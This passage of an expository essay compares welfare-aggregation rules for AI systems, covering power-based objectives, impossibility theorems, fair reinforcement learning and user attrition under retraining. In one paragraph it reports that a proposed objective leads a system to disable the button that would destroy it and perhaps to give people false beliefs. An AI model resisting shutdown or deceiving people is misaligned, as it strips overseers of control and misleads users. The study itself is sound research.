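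The newer paper derives the formula from conditions on P, which must depend only on how much power each person has and not on their names, vary continuously, rise whenever anyone's power rises, and satisfy separability. P must therefore depend on a sum of terms f(I), one per person. A further condition, delay invariance, requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's chances of attaining every goal are scaled down by the same factor. This scaling takes the same number of bits from everyone, and only three shapes of f then preserve every ranking: a rising exponential, a straight line, and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero but never reaches it.

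Only the third shape meets a condition called limited trade-off, which requires that if two people start with equal power, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other can make up for. If f is a straight line or a rising exponential, it grows without limit, so a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to the other. The Pigou-Dalton condition, applied to bits, also selects the third shape, as does the paper's condition that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged. A designer who finds limited trade-off too strong would therefore have to give up the other two conditions as well.

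Heitzig and Potham then work out how well the formula protects a person's last bit. Suppose one person would fall from one bit to zero while k others, who also start at one bit, would gain. Before the change, the k + 1 people's penalties add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards the loser's penalty alone is 1, and the others' penalties are still above zero. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the total starts at 1 or less and ends above 1, so P falls no matter how much the others gain. With ξ = 3, this holds for up to seven others.

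The protection ends with one more beneficiary. With 2^ξ beneficiaries, the penalties total 1 + 2^(−ξ) at first. If each beneficiary rises to x bits, the total becomes 1 + 2^(ξ(1−x)), which is lower whenever x is greater than 2. With ξ = 3, the system would therefore take away one person's last choice if that raised eight others from two options each to more than four. A designer could set ξ at 33, which protects the last bit against 8.6 billion beneficiaries, more people than are alive today.

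Even then, the protection holds only if each beneficiary already has a bit. If one of them has none, the system can increase its objective by taking another person's only bit and giving this one slightly more than a bit. Because the objective is anonymous, swapping the two people's positions would leave its value unchanged, so the small extra gain makes the transfer an improvement at any ξ.

The paper offers theory and toy cases, and leaves tests in large environments to later work. In one case, a system that divides resources between two people generally prefers an equal split, but it concentrates the resources if power grows steeply enough with them. In another, the system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person who relies on it would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another where that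 would help them coordinate. They acknowledge that the set of goals can distort the measure of power, for instance if the system divides some goals into many more variants than others. A person whose goals it divides finely would look more powerful than they are, so a rule this averse to inequality would give them less help.

### Protecting the one or protecting the many

Raising inequality aversion makes it rarer for a power mean to sacrifice one person for small benefits to many, but more common for it to sacrifice many people for a small benefit to someone badly off. In a version of Scanlon's case, Jones falls from 100 to 1 if the rescuers wait, while each viewer falls from 100 to 99.99 if they don't. The middle column of the table shows roughly how large the audience must be before a power mean favours waiting. The last column shows, for a separate choice, how many people could fall from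 100 to 50 with the power mean still favouring a gain of 0.01 for someone whose welfare is 1.

| p | Viewers needed to outweigh Jones | People whose welfare the rule would halve for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | none |
| 0 | 46,000 | none |
| −1 | 990,000 | none |
| −3 | 3.3 billion | 4,201 |
| −5 | 20 trillion | more than 15 million |

At p = −5, no audience on Earth could outweigh Jones, but the same rule would favour halving the welfare of millions for a gain that the worst-off person might not notice. With ξ = 33, Heitzig and Potham's objective would likewise favour lowering more than 1.7 billion people from ten bits to one in order to raise a single person from zero bits to 0.01.

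Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) proved in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that, under some ordinary conditions, no formula can rule out both kinds of sacrifice. Under these conditions, a rule that never lets tiny gains to many well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person has to be maximin or a refinement of it, such as leximin.

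*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2023) states the conditions exactly. The first, minimal non-aggregation, lets the rule's designer choose four numbers: a poverty level, a higher affluence level, a gain and a smaller loss. Suppose a worst-off person receives the gain but stays below the poverty level, while some of the best-off people suffer the loss but stay above the affluence level. The rule must not count this change as worse overall, however many people suffer the loss. The other conditions are transitivity, weak Pareto, the weak Pigou-Dalton condition and replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if we copy every person in them the same number of times.

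To see how these lead to maximin, suppose the gain is 2 units and the loss is 1. At the start, 20,000 people are at 1 and 80,000 are at 200.

1. Raise one poor person from 1 to 3 and take one unit from each of the 80,000. By minimal non-aggregation, this is no worse.
2. Share the 2 units among all 20,000 poor people, so that each has 1.0001. By the Pigou-Dalton condition, this is no worse either.
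3. Repeat both steps until the assistant has done them a hundred times. The poor are now at 1.01 and the others at 100, and by transitivity this is at least as good as the start.
4. The population is 20,000 copies of a group of five. By replication invariance, (1.01, 100, 100, 100, 100) is therefore at least as good as (1, 200, 200, 200, 200).

The designer accepted only that a gain of 2 could outweigh many losses of 1, and must now accept halving four people's welfare for a gain of 0.01. With more copies, the gain could be as small as we like. So the rule cannot also satisfy an aggregation condition under which a small enough loss to one person should not block large enough gains to everyone else.

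The sum rule and every power mean with a finite p violate the theorem's minimal non-aggregation condition, because enough tiny gains can always outweigh a large loss. Maximin and leximin satisfy that condition but violate the aggregation condition. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict between the conditions doesn't depend on ranking every pair of outcomes. It remains even if the only requirement on "better than" is that it never runs in a circle, and a parallel conflict arises for theories that only specify which options are permissible.

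Many people seem to hold the views that are incompatible under the theorem. In *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden (2010) asked respondents about both kinds of sacrifice in a questionnaire on incomes. In one scenario, people on £50,000 a year would each lose £1 so that someone on £10,000 could gain. In the other, one person would lose £1 so that others could gain £100 each. A majority rejected both tyrannies. That isn't irrational, since they can give up one of the other conditions, and the question is which one can be given up with the least loss.

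### Giving up a condition

Dropping the Pigou-Dalton condition does little to avoid the contradiction, although the condition is less obvious to the public than to economists. In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) report a web experiment with a representative sample of the French population, in which up to 60 per cent of respondents rejected standard transfers from a richer person to a poorer one as a way of reducing inequality. Those answers concern income, not welfare. Even without the condition, the contradiction returns if the designer's chosen numbers allow a worst-off person's guaranteed gain to be spread over enough separate cases without any transfers. Fleurbaey and colleagues construct an example with 500 people that doesn't use the condition.

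A rule can avoid this problem if it drops replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a "geometric" Gini rule that gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next person 2, then 4, 8 and so on. The worst-off person's weight is greater than all the other weights combined. A gain to that person therefore outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others, but a large enough gain to the others can still outweigh a small loss to the worst-off person.

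A drawback of the rule is that duplicating everyone in a group can reverse its ranking of outcomes. With two people, the rule scores (5, 5) at 15 and (3, 10) at 16, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. With two copies of each person, the equal outcome ranks higher, at 75 to 66. An assistant following the rule would therefore choose the unequal outcome for two identical pairs if it served them separately, but the equal outcome if it served them together.

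Sakamoto identifies a worse problem with rules of this kind. As the population grows, they give almost no weight to better-off people. He considers a population of a million and a rule that applies weights to the square root of each person's welfare, with the weights shrinking by only about 1 per cent with each step up the ranking. In the first option, everyone has 100. In the second, 999,000 people have 300, 999 have 100 and one has 90. The rule ranks the first option higher, even though the second would triple the welfare of almost everyone and reduce one person's by a tenth.

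The January 2025 revision of his own proposal first splits the aggregation condition in two. One version requires that large gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss. The other requires this only when the large gains go to a fixed share of the population. The fixed-number version conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without replication invariance or the Pigou-Dalton condition, but the fixed-share version does not, as long as the rule can violate replication invariance.

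The rule Sakamoto uses to prove this takes average welfare and subtracts a penalty for poverty. With a poverty line θ and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the score is

V = (1 − λ) × (average welfare) − λ × (total shortfall below θ)

Population size affects the two parts differently. The average divides each gain by the size of the population, so a gain of one unit to everyone adds only 1 − λ to the score. The shortfall is a total, so one poor person's gain of one unit adds at least λ, however large the population. If λ is 0.2, a gain of 5 units to someone who stays below the line raises the score by at least 1, while a loss of one unit to everyone above the line lowers it by at most 0.8. Losses that small therefore can't outweigh the poor person's gain, however many people bear them. But if most of the population gains a lot, the rise in the average outweighs a small increase in the shortfall.

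This rule can also reverse its ranking of two outcomes when everyone in the group is duplicated. With λ still at 0.2 and the line at 10, it ranks (0, 40) above (10, 12), by 14 to 8.8. With ten copies of each person, the average stays the same but the total shortfall is ten times as large, so the rule ranks the second outcome higher, by 8.8 to −4. The reversal is defensible, since ten people in poverty may matter more than one, but it gives whoever draws the group's boundaries some influence over who loses.

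The ratio condition prevents only sacrifices for small gains. Sakamoto gives an example named after Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. In it, the poverty line is 0 and λ is 0.2. If one person falls from 0 to −100 so that everyone else rises from 100 to 200, the score rises from 80 to 140. Sakamoto suggests capping how much welfare above a certain level can add to the score, and concedes that large gains to people who are already well off would then add almost nothing.

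### Letting only comparable claims add up

Some philosophers would rather give up consistency between choices. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve defended a form of limited aggregation, which adds up people's claims to be helped but leaves out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many people's paralysis can then outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches can. This view fits common judgements about Jones and the World Cup better than any rule discussed so far, and it explains why numbers matter in some cases and not in others.

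Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and that an assistant can help one of three groups:

- one person with 100 units at stake
- 20 people with 12 units each
- 1,000 people with 1.5 units each

The assistant helps the 20 rather than the single person, because claims of 12 are strong enough to count against a claim of 100, and 20 of them total 240. It helps the 1,000 rather than the 20, because claims of 1.5 count against claims of 12 and total 1,500. But it helps the single person rather than the 1,000, because claims of 1.5 are too weak to count against a claim of 100. Each group loses to another, so an assistant that kept revising its plan by comparing two groups at a time would never settle on a plan.

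If all three options are available, the weakest claims are excluded and the assistant helps the 20. That ends the circle, but if helping the single person is then no longer an option, the assistant switches to the 1,000. Whether the 20 get help therefore depends on an option that the assistant wasn't going to choose. Anyone who can add options can exploit this by including one person with a very strong claim to disqualify a large group with weak ones.

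Comparing complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon does, has similar results. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure a person's complaint by how far the square root of their welfare falls short of what it would be in the other outcome, and prefer the outcome with the smaller maximum complaint. On that test (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). They can remove this circle by instead measuring each complaint against the best the person could get from any available option. But then an outcome can be permissible when many options are open and impermissible when only some of those remain. Two of the three authors think no acceptable theory can work this way, and the third disagrees.

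The third author's position is easier to defend for a person facing a single emergency than for software that makes thousands of related choices. A person rarely faces all the pairs of options that make up a circle, but a system that searches a long list of options will face many of them, and its designer has to decide in advance which comparison comes first.

### Rights as constraints

Rights, like floors, remove options before any rule ranks the rest. The theorem leaves rights out by assuming that only the distribution of benefits matters. Fleurbaey and colleagues would reject that assumption as a general view of morality, since it treats forcing someone to go jogging the same as persuading them to, if the benefits are equal. But they point out that the conflict still arises among the options that violate nobody's rights.

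How much a right protects people depends on what they already have. A right not to lose welfare would block the first step of the proof, which takes a unit from each of 80,000 people. It would also forbid every tax that pays for somebody else's treatment. Like a floor at each person's starting level, it would still let the assistant leave Cy unhelped, so he would need a right to a share of the help.

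Heitzig and Potham defend their strong inequality aversion by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. Their formula gives great weight to a person's last bit, but 2^ξ beneficiaries can still outweigh it, so the formula does not create a right that the system may never violate. They also consider turning their measure of long-term power into a constraint, for example by forbidding any action that lowers it, but warn that the system might then have no permissible action. Because that constraint protects an aggregate, it would still let the system take one person's last bit if enough others gained, so protecting individuals would require a separate limit for each person.

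## Chance and time: when the order of averaging decides who loses

So far, the results of most of the assistant's choices have been certain. When chance decides who gets what, a designer has to average over the possible outcomes, and can apply the aggregation rule before or after averaging.

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to something indivisible that is worth 1 unit to whoever gets it, and the assistant tosses a fair coin to decide who does. Each has an expected welfare of 0.5, so the minimum of the expectations is 0.5. But one of them always ends up with 0, so the expected minimum is 0. Economists call the first calculation ex ante, because it uses people's prospects before the toss, and the second ex post, because it uses what they end up with.

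The sum rule gives 1 either way, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For maximin, power means with p below 1 and generalised Gini rules, the ex post score is never higher than the ex ante score. Under maximax it is never lower, and the coin flip scores 0.5 ex ante and 1 ex post.

The assistant's 12 hours show how much the order can matter. With constant returns, the assistant could draw one name and give that person the whole day, with chances of 18 per cent for Ana, 27 per cent for Ben and 55 per cent for Cy. Each of them would then expect about 6.5 units, the amount that the maximin split would give them for certain. Ex ante maximin therefore rates the two options equally, even though the draw leaves two of the three people with nothing.

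### Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's theorem implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the good to Ana outright. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. He rejected Harsanyi's second premise, that if the group is indifferent between two outcomes, a lottery between them is exactly as good as either.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) side with Diamond and cite a trial that followed an 1841 shipwreck. A seaman named Holmes had helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge held that the crew should have drawn lots. Drawing lots also leaves less room for prejudice and corruption.

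One objection to Diamond's reasoning is that the assistant could never stop tossing the coin. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, the choice is again between giving her the good and tossing a coin, so the assistant should toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that the rule should take the first toss into account. In their example, a coin decides which of two people gets a treatment worth 10 units, and there are also two shares of money to divide between them. One share is worth 2 units to a person and both are worth 3. The rule multiplies the two people's expected welfare.

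Before the toss, the best plan is to give each person one share. Both then expect 7 units, for a product of 49, compared with 42.25 if the loser gets both shares. If Ana wins the treatment and the assistant then considers only what can still happen, it gives Ben all the money, because that scores 10 × 3 = 30 and keeping the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24. If it instead averages each person's welfare over both sides of the coin, including the side that didn't come up, it keeps the plan, because keeping it scores 49 and changing it scores 45.

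This makes the assistant consistent, but Ben ends up with 2 units instead of 3 because of a toss he might have won. The method sets no limit on how much he can lose. When everyone faces the same chances, their expectations are equal, so the lowest expectation is also the average, and ex ante maximin ranks options the same way as the sum rule. Suppose a lottery takes 900,000 units from one randomly chosen person in a population of a million and gives one unit to each of the others. Everyone's expected welfare rises by about 0.1 units, so the lottery is an improvement under ex ante maximin, however badly off the loser is afterwards.

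*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a related "callousness objection" to judging risky practices by people's prospects alone. Such a view cannot explain why victims ought to prefer compensation for the harm they suffer over compensation for the risk they ran.

In a different reply to Diamond, Harsanyi pointed out that birth and life history already distribute advantages at random, and asked why an official lottery would be fairer than this natural one. Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can make a second one unnecessary, so their view doesn't require anyone to reshuffle people's genes. But they don't say when to start counting past luck. If a designer starts before birth, the designer can treat almost any misfortune as a loss in a fair lottery.

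### Judging the outcomes

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends the ex post approach. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the winner's name. An impartial judge who opened it would find (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, so leaving it closed should make no difference. A coin toss is like the closed envelope, because one person is bound to win and the judge doesn't yet know which. Fleurbaey suggests that the coin seems fairer because we suspect favouritism when someone hands Ana the prize. If an earlier toss had picked her, giving her the prize would seem just as fair.

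That explains much of the appeal of Diamond's example. It doesn't remove the conflict, as three plans that Fleurbaey takes from earlier work show.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Minimum of expectations | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin picks one winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

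Many people find each plan better than the one above it. Ex ante maximin ranks the last two equally, and ex post maximin ranks the first two equally. Some economists have proposed a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post score, which produces the order many people favor. But people's ranking depends on what is at stake. If zero means death, the third plan has a 50 per cent chance of killing both people, and many would prefer one certain death to that.

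The choice between the approaches also affects rescues. Suppose ten trapped miners each have a 50 per cent chance of dying. On average, a rescue would save two of them, while spending the same money on prevention would save three people among a million who each face a tiny risk. Ex ante maximin favours the rescue because the miners have the worst prospects. Counting expected deaths favours prevention because it saves one more life on average, even though this means abandoning ten identified people to save others we can't identify.

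The ex post approach also has a drawback, since it can reject a plan that everyone would choose for themselves. Ex post maximin rejects the lottery among a million people, even though the lottery improves everyone's prospects. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) accept this consequence and argue that higher expected value for each person is not enough to justify a plan when those who end up worst off lose substantially.

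### Two objectives for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It receives a reward after each step, and its return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one complete run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the program affects several people, it can keep a separate return for each of them, giving a vector R. The designer then has two possible objectives:

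- W(E[R]), the welfare of expected returns, which is the ex ante version
- E[W(R)], the expected welfare of returns, which is the ex post version

Suppose an episode can end with returns of (9, 1), (1, 9) or (4, 4) for Ana and Ben, and W is the Nash product, which multiplies their returns. Choosing each of the first two outcomes half the time gives expected returns of (5, 5), so W(E[R]) is 25, but the product in every episode is 9, so E[W(R)] is 9. The equal outcome scores 16 on both objectives. W(E[R]) is therefore higher for the mixture, and E[W(R)] is higher for the equal outcome. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-step problem with the same three products.

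W(E[R]) permits episodes in which someone does very badly, as long as other episodes make up for them. E[W(R)] permits the same person to do badly in every episode. If (4, 4) isn't available, choosing (9, 1) every time scores 9, the same as mixing it with (1, 9), so the objective doesn't discourage always putting Ben last.

Researchers disagree about which objective is fair. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose E[W(R)] to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only W(E[R]) properly guarantees fair treatment.

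W(E[R]) and E[W(R)] are closer when the same people take part in many draws. If a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben gets each of 100 indivisible goods, each expects 50, and whoever gets fewer receives about 46 on average. Each person's expectation is close to what they will receive, so the two objectives nearly agree. With a single good, such as a transplant, nobody receives the expected amount, and E[W(R)] better reflects how the loser fares.

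### Why step-by-step methods fail

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the next reward plus the expected value of the situation that follows. The program can then find the best action in each situation without considering how it got there or what it would have done in other situations. This method works for the sum rule because the group's total is a sum over steps. It generally fails when W is curved, and the reason is different for each objective.

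Under E[W(R)], the best action can depend on the past. Suppose one of Ana, Ben and Cy receives a unit at random, and a program then gives one unit each to two of the three. A program with memory can leave out whoever got the first unit, so everyone ends with one unit and the Nash product is 1. Without memory, it leaves out that person only a third of the time. Otherwise someone ends with nothing and the product is 0, so the expected product is 1/3. Fan and colleagues show that with n people, the expected product without memory is at most 1/n.

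The remedy is to include everyone's rewards so far in the description of the situation. The program can then treat the change in W at each step as its reward, and the Bellman equation works again. But the number of situations can grow very quickly with the number of people. Fan and colleagues prove that even getting within a certain constant factor of the best expected Nash score is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, combines a record of past rewards with estimates of future ones, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

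Under W(E[R]), the value of an action depends on what the policy does in situations that may never arise in the same episode. Giving Ana 9 after heads is a good choice only if Ben gets 9 after tails. So the program can't improve its choices one situation at a time, but it can optimise how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Expected returns are weighted sums of these frequencies, so if W is concave, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall.

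*FairDICE* (2025) uses this approach to learn from recorded data. For maximin, *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that maximise the worst-off group's reward, even with a huge number of overlapping groups. The algorithms are efficient if the program can already solve certain simpler problems.

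Siddique and colleagues' method adjusts a trained program's choices during use, so an operator can add a fairness objective without retraining it. The method keeps track of past rewards, although according to Kim and colleagues' analysis, optimizing W(E[R]) doesn't require this.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, AETDICE, handles both objectives and mixtures of them. They tested it on a simulated taxi serving two groups of passengers and recorded 100 episodes for each policy. With E[W(R)], the taxi consistently served both groups within an episode. With W(E[R]), it served only one group per episode, the first in some and the second in others.

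At step 25 of an episode in which the first group had already had three rides, the E[W(R)] policy switched to the second group, while the W(E[R]) policy continued with the first. In a separate navigation task with three goals, W(E[R]) achieved higher expected returns, but its returns varied much more from one episode to the next.

### Taking turns

When decisions repeat over time, a designer can similarly apply the rule either to each round or to each person's total over all rounds. Suppose the assistant serves Ana and Ben for four rounds. In each round it can give 6 units to one of them or 2 units to each.

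| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Totals | Minimum of totals | Sum of each round's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (24, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Taking turns | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (12, 12) | 12 | 0 |
| Both every round | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 |

Maximin applied to totals selects turn-taking, although in each round someone has nothing. When maximin is applied to each round separately, it selects helping both people every time, which leaves each of them with 4 fewer units overall than turn-taking would. The round-by-round rule also ranks taking turns and always helping Ana equally.

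The case for totals is stronger than the case for expectations, because Ana and Ben live through every round, whereas a coin toss has only one outcome. Fan and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys dessert for a household with conflicting tastes and should remember whose favourite it bought last time. Turn-taking works well for desserts, but if the units were meals, extra meals in one round might not make up for having none in another.

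Comparing people's totals can also leave someone without help when they need it. Suppose Ana has had 5 units in each of the first three rounds and Ben has had 2. In the fourth round Ana falls ill and drops to 0 while Ben stays at 2, and the assistant can raise one of them by 3. If the assistant applies maximin to totals, it helps Ben, because his total is lower, but if it applies maximin to the current round, it helps Ana.

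Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so even strict turn-taking may not produce equal totals. If each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, taking turns gives Ana a discounted total of 10.9 and Ben 9.8, only because she goes first.

Fan and colleagues tested turn-taking with another simulated taxi, averaging results over 50 runs with episodes of 10,000 steps. Maximising a weighted sum of the returns left some routes unserved whatever the weights. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest average Nash score and the second-highest total. A simpler policy that changed routes every 227 steps came close, but finding that interval took a separate search. In a second environment, where three kinds of resource appeared at random, fixed turns worked less well because the program skipped nearby resources when it was not their turn.

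Heitzig and Potham apply their objective to people's power at each moment before combining moments, so a later turn with more power doesn't simply cancel an earlier period without it. They then combine the possible futures. Their objective satisfies a Bellman equation only at one setting of its aversion to uncertainty.

Applying a rule at every step is practical because it produces a single reward that ordinary Bellman methods can handle. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports that a penalty for unequal queues, in traffic that mixes robot and human-driven vehicles, reduced maximum starvation, a measure of how badly the system neglects waiting traffic, by up to 86 per cent compared with other methods. Average waits were 11 to 40 per cent shorter than under one earlier method, but the new policy also penalised conflicts between vehicles,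 so this reduction can't be attributed to the queue penalty alone. Balancing queues doesn't balance drivers' total waits, because someone whose route crosses more junctions can still wait longer on every trip.

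## Who is counted: bystanders and people who leave

The examples so far have counted a fixed group of people. Suppose an online service measures its users' welfare and scores Ana at 9, Ben at 8 and Cy at 1. Cy then gives up and leaves. Ana and Ben are no better or worse off, but the minimum rises from 1 to 8 and the sum falls from 18 to 17, while the maximum stays at 9.

| Measure, over current users | With Cy | Without Cy |
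|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 8.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 8 |
| Number of people below 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 17 |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 |

With a fixed population, the sum and the average always rank outcomes the same way, but when Cy leaves, the sum falls and the average rises. The average rises whenever someone below it leaves, and the minimum cannot fall when anyone leaves. A system that maximises the average or the minimum over its current users can therefore gain by driving out the person it serves worst. That may also be the easiest way to gain. Cy's departure raises the average to 8.5, and to reach that average with him still present, the service would have to raise his welfare from 1 to 8.5.

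Cy's departure lowers the sum only because his number is positive. If the service recorded the same answers on a scale five points lower, the three people would score 4, 3 and −4, and his leaving would raise the sum from 3 to 7. Heitzig and Potham's objective for human power adds a penalty for every person on the list, so it improves whenever anyone leaves the list, however powerful they are.

One fix is to keep Cy on the list and record his welfare after he leaves. If he ends up with nothing, the numbers are (9, 8, 0), and both the average and the minimum fall. If he finds another service and reaches 6 there, both rise, as they should. But a service rarely has data on what happens to people after they leave.

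### The average view in population ethics

Philosophers raise the same problem against average utilitarianism. Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, calls it "Early Death": if the average is what matters, it would be better for lives below the average to end at once. The objection is strongest against an average over the people alive at one time. An average over everyone who ever lives still counts people after they die, so cutting short a life that would have gone on well lowers both that person's lifetime welfare and the average.

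Grill defends a version that takes the average lifetime welfare of each generation or birth cohort and adds up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply that it can rank one outcome above another even though the same people exist in both and all of them are worse off in the higher-ranked one. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to the same cohort and have lifetime welfare of 10 and 4, which gives a score of 7. If they belonged to separate cohorts and had 9 and 3, the score would be 12. They argue that any view that adds up the averages of subpopulations has this fault. A company that adds up average satisfaction across customer segments has the same problem, since it can raise the total by splitting its customers into more segments.

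### How a model loses its minority users

A service can drive people away unintentionally. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services, such as speech recognisers, that repeatedly retrain a model on data from their current users. Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are. A small group adds little to that average, so the model tends to serve it worse. More of its members then leave, and the group has even less effect on the average in the next round of training.

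In their model, the expected size of each group changes from round to round as follows:

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b

R is the group's average loss, b is the number of newcomers each round, and ν(R) is the share of the group's users who stay, which falls as R rises. Suppose this share equals the model's accuracy for the group, and b is 1,000. A group with 80 per cent accuracy settles at 5,000 users, and one with 50 per cent accuracy settles at 2,000. If accuracy is close to 100 per cent, hardly anyone leaves and the group keeps growing.

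Equal treatment can be an unstable equilibrium of this process. Suppose half the users want the number −1 and half want 1. The model must give everyone the same number θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the number they want. With equal groups, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where everyone's loss is 1. Let the share of each group that stays each round be e^(−loss), which is about 37 per cent when the loss is 1. Suppose that by chance the group at 1 is 1 per cent larger than usual and the group at −1 is 1 per cent smaller. Retraining moves θ to 0.01, so the larger group's loss falls to 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to 1.02. Slightly more of the larger group stay, and the imbalance grows to 1.1 per cent. It keeps growing until θ approaches 1, where the smaller group has a loss of 4 and fewer than 2 per cent of its users stay each round.

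Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition. If k groups have equal sizes and equal losses, the equality is unstable whenever

ρ > k(1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here ρ measures how much a small change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses after the model retrains, and |ν′| is how fast retention falls as loss rises. In the example, the two groups' losses change with θ at rates of 2 and −2, and the average loss has a second derivative of 2, so ρ is 4. The right-hand side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, any imbalance grows. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best θ jumps to the larger group's number as soon as the groups differ in size, and no retention function can keep the groups equal.

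They also simulated a classifier serving two groups that began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds.

The company running such a service may see its figures improve. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) points out that a shrinking minority counts for less in overall accuracy, even as the model becomes less accurate for that minority. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time for the majority and 60 per cent for a minority that makes up a fifth of users. Overall accuracy is 88 per cent. If accuracy for the minority falls to 50 per cent and its share of users falls to 2 per cent, overall accuracy rises to 94 per cent.

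### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

A service often can't respond by applying maximin to groups, because it doesn't know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which doesn't need group labels. DRO minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data within a set limit could produce, rather than the average loss in the original data.

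For example, if a group makes up a fifth of users, one possible reweighting counts each of its members five times and everyone else not at all. If the limit allows that reweighting, the worst case is at least as bad as the group's average loss, so lowering the worst case also lowers an upper bound on that loss. The designer has to guess only the size of the smallest group worth protecting. For a group with share α, the limit on distance from the original data is (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a fifth of users and 81 for a tenth.

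In practice, the method leaves out everyone whose loss is below a cut-off and minimises the average squared excess above it. This is the squared-shortfall rule with losses in place of welfare. In the simulated classification task, DRO kept accuracy at about 80 per cent where standard training had failed, and accuracy was still 75 per cent for a minority of 1 per cent.

For a test with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They trained one system with each method at each share of African-American English, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Paid online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use its suggestions for their own writing. The researchers fed the 1,000 responses into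 the retention model.

With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority dialect. If those retention rates held and the number of newcomers stayed the same, the minority dialect would eventually have twice as many users as without DRO. But the experiment assigned workers to a dialect at random, regardless of which one they spoke, and simulated departures from their answers about future use.

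DRO has drawbacks besides leaving the majority slightly worse off. It gives more weight to anyone with a high loss, so it can favor the few members who do badly in a group that does well on average. Corrupted data and deliberate sabotage also produce high losses, so DRO can give them extra weight as if they came from a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it gives more weight to may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. It also can't help a group that has already left, because there is no data from that group to reweight. Related methods now train language models to do better for the group they serve worst, but these usually require knowing who belongs to which group.

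### What has happened on real platforms

Researchers have recently begun to check these predictions against records of real users. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This fits the theory, but niche listeners may differ in other ways that make them leave.

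Their mathematical model has two classes of user and a recommender that learns quickly while users change their habits slowly. The recommender always keeps at least one class, and it keeps both if they look different enough in the data. If they look alike, the niche class drifts away when the popular class's share of users is above a threshold. In the baseline simulation the threshold was 35 per cent, so the niche class disappeared even when the two classes were the same size.

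The threshold also changes as people join and leave. In one run, the popular class's share was 50 per cent and the threshold began at 53 per cent, so use by both classes grew at first. The threshold then fell to 49 per cent, and the niche class left. Retention figures from early in that run would not have shown a problem.

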